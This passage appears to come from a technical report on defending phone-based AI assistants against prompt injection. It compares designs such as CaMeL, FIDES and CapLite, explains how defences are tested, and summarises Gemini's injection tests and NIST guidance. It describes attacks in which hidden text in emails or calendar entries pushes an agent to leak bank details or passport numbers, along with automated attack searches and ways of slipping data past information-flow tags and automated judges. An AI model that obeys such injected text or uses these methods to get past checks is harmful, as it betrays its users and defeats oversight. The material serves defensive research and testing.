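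CertVLA's check runs on whichever build is controlling the robot, unlike a smoothing radius, which is computed in advance. Quantizing the model therefore doesn't invalidate the proof, but the maker would have to recalibrate *Q*ᵢⱼ and *τ* and measure the success rates again.

### Separating instructions from data

Protection by design assumes that hostile text will sometimes deceive the model. Suppose a phone's owner asks an assistant to summarise today's messages and send the summary to Anna. One message contains a hidden instruction to send the owner's bank details to a stranger. If a single model reads the messages and decides what to do next, it may obey that instruction.

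The dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A privileged model receives only the owner's request and plans the steps: read the messages, summarise them, and send the result to Anna. A quarantined model reads the messages and writes the summary but can't use any tools. The hidden instruction may still corrupt the summary, but it can't add a second recipient.

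The quarantined model could also leak private information through a step already in the plan. In one example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection makes the model quote private notes in a reply, which the agent then sends. The software can prevent this by tagging the notes as private and refusing to send anything derived from them. In this example, that also blocks the reply when there is no attack, because the reply always draws on the notes.

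*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines the two ideas in a system called CaMeL. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks a security policy before each tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks.

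CaMeL's original tests recorded two successful injections, but neither clearly broke the design. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain in *The LLMbda Calculus* that one occurred when the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a document the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted this as a successful attack.

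### Later criticism of CaMeL

Garby and colleagues found two ways that information can leak past CaMeL's tags. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if the owner's bank balance is low. CaMeL tags the variable as secret only if the program changes it. If the balance is high, the variable stays "yes" without a tag, and anyone who sees it learns that the balance is high. CaMeL also restarts a program that fails, and each failure can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, so enough restarts could reveal the whole secret. An attacker would probably need the privileged model to write a suitable program first, which makes these leaks harder to exploit than an ordinary injection.

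*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, describes another limit. Untrusted data can't add a step to the plan, but it can influence which planned branch the agent takes.

The loss of usefulness may be a bigger problem. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the policy checks on, it blocked every attack in the completed runs but finished only 37.5% of tasks without an attack. With the checks off, it finished 66.7% or 70.8%, depending on the model, and only a few attacks succeeded. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool or file that the plan would never include, so separating the models was generally enough to stop the attack.

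Attacks on the team's own agent, Randori, succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, and the agent completed between 64.6% and 75% of tasks when not under attack. Randori relies on a machine-checked proof about how information flows through the interpreter. So that the agent can complete tasks, the model can write exceptions into its plan before it reads any untrusted data. In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to follow payment instructions in a file. *AutoDojo* similarly found that attacks succeed much more often when the user names no action and tells the agent to do whatever some content says, which gives control to an attacker who can alter that content.

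Other designs let a little information through. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that can show the planning model a yes-or-no answer about an email instead of its text. An attacker who controls that answer can choose between two planned actions but can't introduce a third. With its policies on, FIDES stopped every real attack in AgentDojo. Using GPT-4o, it completed 41% to 59% of tasks, depending on the type, compared with 70% to 98.8% for an agent without protection. *Twin Agent* (2026) lets short written hints through, which keeps the agent more useful but has no formal guarantee.

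### Can small models run such a scheme?

A phone's model may struggle to write the programs that CaMeL needs. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL and three similar defences on 15 open models, 13 of them with 1.7 to 12 billion weights. In each defence, the agent's own model writes something that ordinary code then enforces: a program for CaMeL, a list of permissions for Progent, a graph of planned steps for IPIGuard, and a plan with a checklist for DRIFT.

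CaMeL stayed secure, but tasks often ended without a working program. This happened on more than 15% of tasks for eight of the 15 models, and on 68% for one eight-billion-parameter model. The other defences usually ran, but the small models wrote rules that let attacks through. Progent failed at least once on 14 of the 15 models, although it had resisted AutoDojo's adaptive attacks well with GPT-4o-mini.

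CapLite, the team's own defence, relies on code rather than security rules written by the model. The code uses tools' descriptions to sort them into those that only read and those that change something. The model proposes its changes before it reads any untrusted data, and the code allows a change only if the user's request states every important detail, such as the recipient, the amount or the web address. "Pay Anna 40 euros" can go ahead, but "Pay the bill in my email" requires the owner to confirm the details.

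The table shows averages for the 15 models. Each defence faced the same standard attack in 13,935 runs.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
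| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

CapLite's zero attack success rate is more convincing than most results from a standard attack, because its code makes the same checks whatever an injection leads the model to propose. Two further attacks aimed at CapLite's design also failed. However, CapLite doesn't control dates, the text of messages or the final answer to the user, so an injection can still put false information in a summary. CapLite also depends on accurate tool descriptions.

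CapLite's main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. Even without an attack, it completed fewer than half as many as the unprotected agent, often because the small model left a necessary step out of its plan. Nobody answered CapLite's requests for confirmation during the evaluation, so the tasks that prompted them counted as failures. These tasks made up 8 to 12% of all failures, so answering the requests would have closed only a small part of the gap.

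Xu and colleagues ran the models with server software, not on phones. If a phone could read 500 tokens a second, reading alone would take about 34 seconds per task with CapLite, 56 seconds without a defence and more than three minutes with CaMeL. Writing tokens is slower, so real times could be longer, although a phone could save time by reusing its work on repeated text.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen need longer plans. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), these plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Small models that have trouble with the shorter plans will probably do worse with the longer ones.

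### Permissions and confirmation

Narrow permissions limit the damage an attack can do without relying on a plan. A summarising assistant that has no permission to send messages can't send the owner's bank details to anyone. A robot's controller can similarly limit the arm's speed and force, regardless of the model's commands. These checks need almost no computation, but the owner loses a function with each permission the maker removes.

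Asking the owner to confirm risky actions preserves more of the agent's usefulness. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate outside the model that checks each action. An approval works only once, for the exact command that will run, so an attacker can't get approval for one command and substitute another. The system reduced attack success from 98.3% to 7.7% on a benchmark of 313 cases, but wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions.

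People also stop reading confirmations if they see too many. Tallam and Miller suggest allowing harmless reads automatically, asking for light confirmation before changes to the user's own files, and requiring stronger approval for payments and outgoing messages. On a phone, the confirmation should show the actual recipient and amount. Ordinary code should fill these in, because an injection can change what the user sees if the model writes the text.

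### Combining defences

If a filter and an independent detector each miss 10% of a fixed set of attacks, only 1% should get past both. An adaptive attacker, however, can keep searching and needs only one attack to succeed. Suppose the attacker has 1,000 wordings that all work on the undefended model. If the two defences fail independently, about ten wordings get past both, so adding the detector makes the search about ten times as long. If both defences miss the same 100 fluent wordings, adding the detector doesn't lengthen the search.

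Three independent checks that each flag 1% of harmless inputs together raise false alarms on about 3%, and running them one after another adds their delays. The most worthwhile checks are therefore those that fail for different reasons. For example, a filter can catch some messages that would corrupt a summary, while CapLite's rules prevent the model from paying a stranger even if the filter misses a malicious message. Similar layers can fail together, as in RSAC's attack on Apple's model, where one disguise defeated both filters.

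### Giving each phone different weights

BMO, the stronger of the two methods described earlier for varying the model between phones, stopped about 69% of attacks from transferring between altered image classifiers. If language models behaved the same way, a message that worked on the attacker's phone would work on about 310,000 of a million others, instead of all of them.

That would help the average owner, but an attacker who wants to reach one person can send several messages. If each had an independent 31% chance of working, five would give the attacker about an 85% chance of succeeding at least once. Variation takes little computation on the phone, but the maker can't test every copy. Protection by design avoids this problem because rules such as CapLite's can be public and identical on every phone.

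### Sending hard cases to a server

A server can run a much larger guard model and keep its weights secret. The phone could decide easy cases itself and send uncertain ones to the server. If it sent 10% of messages and each took an extra half-second, the average delay would rise by only 0.05 seconds. But a phone that handles 1,000 messages a day would send 100 of them to the company running the server, and the scheme would fail without a connection. Sending messages also uses energy, possibly more than the phone saves by not running a larger guard itself.

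An adaptive attacker would target the phone's decision about which cases to send to the server. If the phone wrongly treats 5% of an attacker's messages as obviously safe, those messages never reach the server, so even a perfect guard there can't stop them. An attacker can also make easy cases look hard, as in the latency attack described earlier that overloads a server.

The maker can avoid both problems by choosing which cases to send to the server based on the action instead of the text. If every payment to a new recipient requires a server check, no wording can make the payment look exempt. The server may then need to see only the user's request and the proposed payment, which also improves privacy.

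### Comparing the costs

The table includes three protections from earlier sections for comparison. The overheads were measured on different tasks and hardware, so they show what each protection requires but not which has the lowest overhead. None of the results for CaMeL, FIDES or CapLite comes from a phone.

| Protection | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Cost | Hardware tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
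| Randomized smoothing | Label stays the same within radius *R* | Small changes to pixel values; same build | 0.15 s to predict, 110 s to certify an image | Desktop graphics processor |
| Integer-only smoothing | Same kind of guarantee | Same | 4–5 times faster than decimal versions | General-purpose processors and mobile devices |
| CertVLA | Accepted movements stay close to those with the patch hidden | Attack fits a fixed square in each camera image | At least *K* + 2 model runs per decision with *K* masks, from the algorithm | Simulator and one physical arm |
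| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add steps to the plan | Trusted request; correct program, policies and tags | 3.3 times the tokens of an unprotected agent | Server software |
| FIDES | Untrusted data can't trigger actions the policy forbids | Correct labels and policies | 41–59% of tasks completed, down from 70–98.8% | GPT-4o on a hosted service |
| CapLite | No added changes and no recipient or amount the user didn't state or confirm | Trusted request; accurate tool descriptions | 28.1% of tasks completed, down from 59.4%; 39% fewer tokens | Server software |
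| Adversarial training | None | Attacks resemble those in training | About 8 times the training work with a seven-step attack; no added work on the device | Jetson boards, a laptop and a desktop for latency attacks |
| Small filter (LiteLMGuard) | None | Attacks resemble those in training | About 135 ms per prompt | Three phones |
| Trusted hardware (TZ-LLM) | Operating system can't read the weights | No physical or side-channel attack | First token 5.2–28.3% later than in a comparable unprotected system | Small computer board with 16 GB |

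## How should a defence be tested before it ships?

Adversarial training and small filters have no guarantee, and the other protections in the table work only when their assumptions hold. A maker therefore has to attack its own product before release. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains how to run such a test and recognise a bad one. Its advice is for researchers who defend image classifiers, but most of it also applies to an assistant on a phone.

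### A claim that a test can refute

The maker should start by writing down the threat model in a claim specific enough to test, such as "A stranger who owns the same phone, knows how the defence works and can send messages of up to 2,000 characters can't make the assistant forward the owner's other messages." One working attack within those limits refutes the claim. An attack that needs 5,000 characters falls outside them, but it may show that the claim was too narrow to be useful. "Our assistant resists prompt injection" is too vague to test, because the maker could dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic.

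The testers need the design, the code and the weights. Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. A random number that the phone draws for each request can meet both conditions, but a hidden sentence in the assistant's prompt that is the same on every phone probably meets neither.

### Attacking the whole system

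Before choosing an attack, testers should list reasons the defence might fail, as Tramèr and colleagues did for each of their 13 defences. If a filter reads only the beginning of a long message, for instance, they should try long messages. Each attempt must then go through everything that ships, including the filter, model, tools and operating system permissions.

Testers should also run the attack with the defence switched off. If the attack still fails, either it is faulty or the model can't do what the attacker wants, as is often the case with small models. To find out which, a tester can type the attacker's instruction as if it were the owner's request. If the assistant can't forward a message for its owner, for example, its failure to forward one for an attacker is no evidence that the defence works.

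### How long to keep attacking

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the attacker's budget to check that the success rate has stopped rising. Suppose a search breaks 31 of 100 tasks with 200 queries per task, 44 with 400, 52 with 800 and 53 with 1,600. A tester who stopped at 200 queries would miss about two-fifths of the failures found with 1,600, while doubling from 800 to 1,600 adds only one. The success rate may also level off because the search is stuck, so testers should restart it from different points and try a different kind of attack.

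Testers should report the whole series of results, with the time, money and skill each step took. A maker learns much more from "52% after 800 queries, or about 67 minutes per task on one phone" than from "52%".

If the testers use several attacks, they also have to decide how to combine the results. Carlini and colleagues count a task as broken if any attack succeeds on it:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a} S_i(a)$$

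Here *n* is the number of tasks, and *S*ᵢ(*a*) is 1 if attack *a* succeeds on task *i* and 0 if it doesn't. If two attacks each succeed on 30 of 100 tasks, with no overlap, the result is 60%. This measure suits a jailbreaker, who sees each reply and can switch attacks. Someone who can send a stranger only one message has to choose an attack in advance, so the success rate of the best single attack is more relevant.

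The report also needs the false-positive rate and the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant still completes.

### Signs of a weak test

Some test results show that an attack isn't working properly. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the best white-box attack should do at least as well as the best black-box one. If it does worse, the tester should suspect the attack before crediting the defence. The table lists this and other signs of a faulty attack, mostly from Carlini and colleagues.

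| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | The defence hides its gradient | Use a substitute gradient |
| One large step beats many small ones | The attack with small steps is faulty | Check whether each step increases the loss |
| Allowing larger changes lowers the success rate | The search is faulty | Fix it and repeat the test |
| An attack on images fails even with unlimited changes | The attack is faulty, since it could turn every image solid grey | Fix it and repeat the test |
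| An attack on a randomised defence fails even when the random choices are fixed | Randomness isn't what stopped the attack | Make it work with fixed choices first |
| Old attacks beat ones adapted to the defence | The adapted search gets poor feedback | Report the higher rate and improve the search |

Carlini and colleagues warn that satisfying every item on their checklist does not show that a defence works, because a useless defence could do the same. They also advise against testing a defence only with the attacks used in training.

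### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer's tests of its own model. In the main scenarios, an attacker hides text in an email or calendar entry that Gemini reads while helping the user. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a function that sends the attacker a private detail from the conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know the detail in advance, so the same text has to work in many conversations. The team developed each attack on one set of invented conversations and measured its success on 500 others.

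Three automated attacks searched for text that would make the target model issue a harmful call. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes a text, the target returns the probability that it will make the call, and another model suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that raise this probability. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses only the target's output, and scores each attempt by how many edits would turn that output into the harmful call. In every scenario, at least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.0 without defences in more than 70% of conversations. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

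The team then tried eight defences on the calendar scenario. The table shows the success rate of the best of the three attacks, first with texts developed against the undefended model and then with texts developed against the defence.

| Defence | What it does | Not adapted | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Describes prompt injection and gives examples | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the retrieved text as untrusted | 75.2% | 82.4% |
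| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the retrieved text, not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Flags improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks the model whether an attack has succeeded | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved data classifier | Checks whether the response obeys the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
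| User instruction classifier | Checks whether the response fits the user's request | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adapting the attacks raised the best result against six of the eight defences. Results fell against the other two, the perplexity filter and the retrieved data classifier, but a real attacker could still use the older texts, so the success rates against them are at least 99.8% and 68.2% respectively. Shi and colleagues suspect that these two defences gave the search poor feedback, much as an obfuscated gradient does. Testers need to run both kinds of attack, because a tester who ran only the adapted ones would have rated the retrieved data classifier as one of the best defences.

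### What adversarial fine-tuning achieved

For Gemini 2.5, the team added successful attacks to the training data. A fourth program rewrote the texts from the three searches into thousands of variants. To get responses for Gemini to learn, the team ran the attacked conversations with the Warning defence on and kept only responses that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. The team also trained Gemini with reinforcement learning. They noticed no loss of general ability.

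Attack texts that the team had developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time when replayed on Gemini 2.5. New attacks on Gemini 2.5 did much better, with an average success rate of 42.1% across three attacks and two scenarios, compared with 89.4% on Gemini 2.0. The individual results varied widely. In the calendar scenario, whose function the team had left out of the training data, Beam Search's success rate fell from 98.6% to zero, but TAP's fell only from 100% to 94.6%.

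Even these results may be too favourable, because the training data came from the same three attacks used in the test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much protection the training gives against other attacks.

Adding the Warning defence to Gemini 2.5 reduced TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same defence, the rate on Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so most of the protection in this scenario seems to come from the warning. A warning adds only a few tokens to each request, which makes it attractive for a phone. But the team thinks it may work better in their simple tests than in harder ones, since each attack needed only one function call. The warning could also stop the assistant from sharing details that the owner wants shared.

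### Which lessons carry over to a phone

The exact percentages don't apply to a phone. These versions of Gemini ran on Google's servers, and the tests covered the model without the other safeguards in Google's products. The attackers could see outputs or probabilities but not the weights, so a phone maker would have to add gradient attacks to its own tests.

The difference between replayed and new attacks probably carries over to constrained devices, because it comes from the testing method. Testing one text in many unseen conversations probably carries over too, since someone attacking phones may send the same message to thousands of people. TAP found its best text against Gemini 2.5 in 2,160 queries in each scenario. At five seconds per query, that would take three hours on a single phone.

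Shi and colleagues also found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack, so a maker who replaces the model on a phone with a more capable one can't assume the old test results still apply.

### Testing every build on real hardware

Each build a phone maker ships needs a paired comparison like Kaya's with the original 16-bit model, on harmless prompts as well as hostile ones.

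The number of prompts depends on *ψ*, the share on which the two versions get different verdicts, and *δ*, the smallest overall change that the maker wants to detect:

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{\psi}{\delta^2}$$

In Kaya's forced-start test of Qwen2.5-3B, the verdicts differed on 18% of requests. At that rate, a tester who runs the same prompts on both builds needs about 565 of them for about an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. With different prompts for each build, the tester would need about 1,000 per build. Detecting a two-point change takes about 3,500 prompts, even when both builds get the same ones.

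The tests have to run on actual phones, including phones that are hot, low on battery or short of memory. A filter that works in the laboratory may run out of time on an old phone with ten apps open. The maker needs to know whether the phone then blocks the message or lets it through unchecked.

### A test matrix for six builds

Suppose a maker ships one model in 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit formats, each on a new chip and an old one. That makes six builds to compare with the 16-bit original. If each query takes five seconds, a paired comparison using 565 hostile and 565 harmless prompts takes about 1.6 hours per build, and a full adaptive search of 100 tasks with 800 queries each takes 111 hours. Running both on all six builds would take about 676 hours of phone time for every release.

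The maker can reduce this by running the paired comparison on every build and the full search on three.

| Build | Paired comparison | Full adaptive search | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, new chip | Yes | Every other release | Smallest rounding errors |
| 8-bit, old chip | Yes | In the releases between | Smallest rounding errors |
| 4-bit, new chip | Yes | Yes | Most owners have this build |
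| 4-bit, old chip | Yes | Only if another test raises doubts | Same weights as on the new chip |
| 2-bit, new chip | Yes | Only if another test raises doubts | Same weights as on the old chip |
| 2-bit, old chip | Yes | Yes | Largest rounding errors and least time for a defence |

Each release then gets a full search on every format and at least one on each chip. The testers replay every successful attack on the other five builds, which takes about two hours at most. The total falls to about 345 hours, which 20 suitable phones could finish in under a day.

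If a paired comparison or a replay gives a worse result than expected, that build gets a full search too. With six comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26% if the comparisons are independent, but a false alarm only leads to an extra search. The larger risk is that one untested build has a weakness that neither the prompts nor the replayed attacks reveal.

Updates also need testing. After a change to the weights, the filter or the tools, the maker has to search for attacks again, because only replaying old ones would repeat the mistake the Gemini team avoided. After a change to the runtime software alone, the paired comparisons and replays may be enough. If the filter and the model can update separately, some phones will run a new filter with an old model, and the maker has to test that combination or prevent it.

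### Zero successes in 300 trials

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the success rate is zero. With a true success rate of *p*, 300 independent trials all fail with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If none of 300 attack trials succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is about 1%. For larger tests with no successes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. A phone can pass the 300-trial test and still be compromised by an attacker who keeps trying. If the maker divides the 300 trials equally among six builds, each build gets only 50 trials and its bound is 5.8%.

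The bound also applies only to the attack in the test, on prompts like those in the test. Another attack might work every time.

Random tests are a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion tests. An adaptive search may find the same fault quickly.

### When the automated judge is wrong

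Testers can't read 80,000 replies per build, so they usually have a language model decide which attacks succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with human labels on replies from four open models, the smallest with one billion weights. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample was unusually hard because people labelled only replies that another judge had already marked as harmful. That left out most plain refusals, which are easier to classify.

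The errors matter most when an attacker makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless reply in 1,000 as harmful, it has a 63% chance of recording at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts at a request, even if every reply is harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random variations of a request, gained disproportionately from such errors. A search that optimises the judge's score may also exploit the judge's errors, so the testers should use a different judge for the final count.

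The paper suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are correct. If the judge reports a 40% success rate and people agree with 60 of 100 sampled "harmful" verdicts, the corrected rate is 24%. This doesn't account for attacks that the judge missed. Kaya's judge labelled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start replies harmful, whereas hand labelling found 38.3%. People should therefore check samples of both "harmful" and "harmless" verdicts, separately for each build and attack.

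For prompt injections, testers can often use ordinary code instead of a judge to check whether the assistant called the forbidden function with the private data, as Shi and colleagues did.

### Standards and official guidance

The best-known official document is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency. It provides common terms for attacks and protections, and is meant as a basis for later standards and practice guides. A maker can use these terms to write a threat model that outsiders will understand. But using them doesn't show that a defence works, and the taxonomy is not a certification test for phones.

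NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives more practical advice, which is also not legally binding. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, recommends adapting attacks to each system, repeating them, and reporting results separately for each harmful task. In CAISI's tests of an agent built on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks were developed in one simulated workplace but also worked in three other environments.

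In another test, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average attack success rate over five harmful tasks from 57% to 80%. That average hid large differences between the tasks in how often attacks succeeded and how much damage they would do. A maker deciding whether to ship needs to know whether the assistant sent a harmless email to a stranger or ran a malicious program, even though both are failures.
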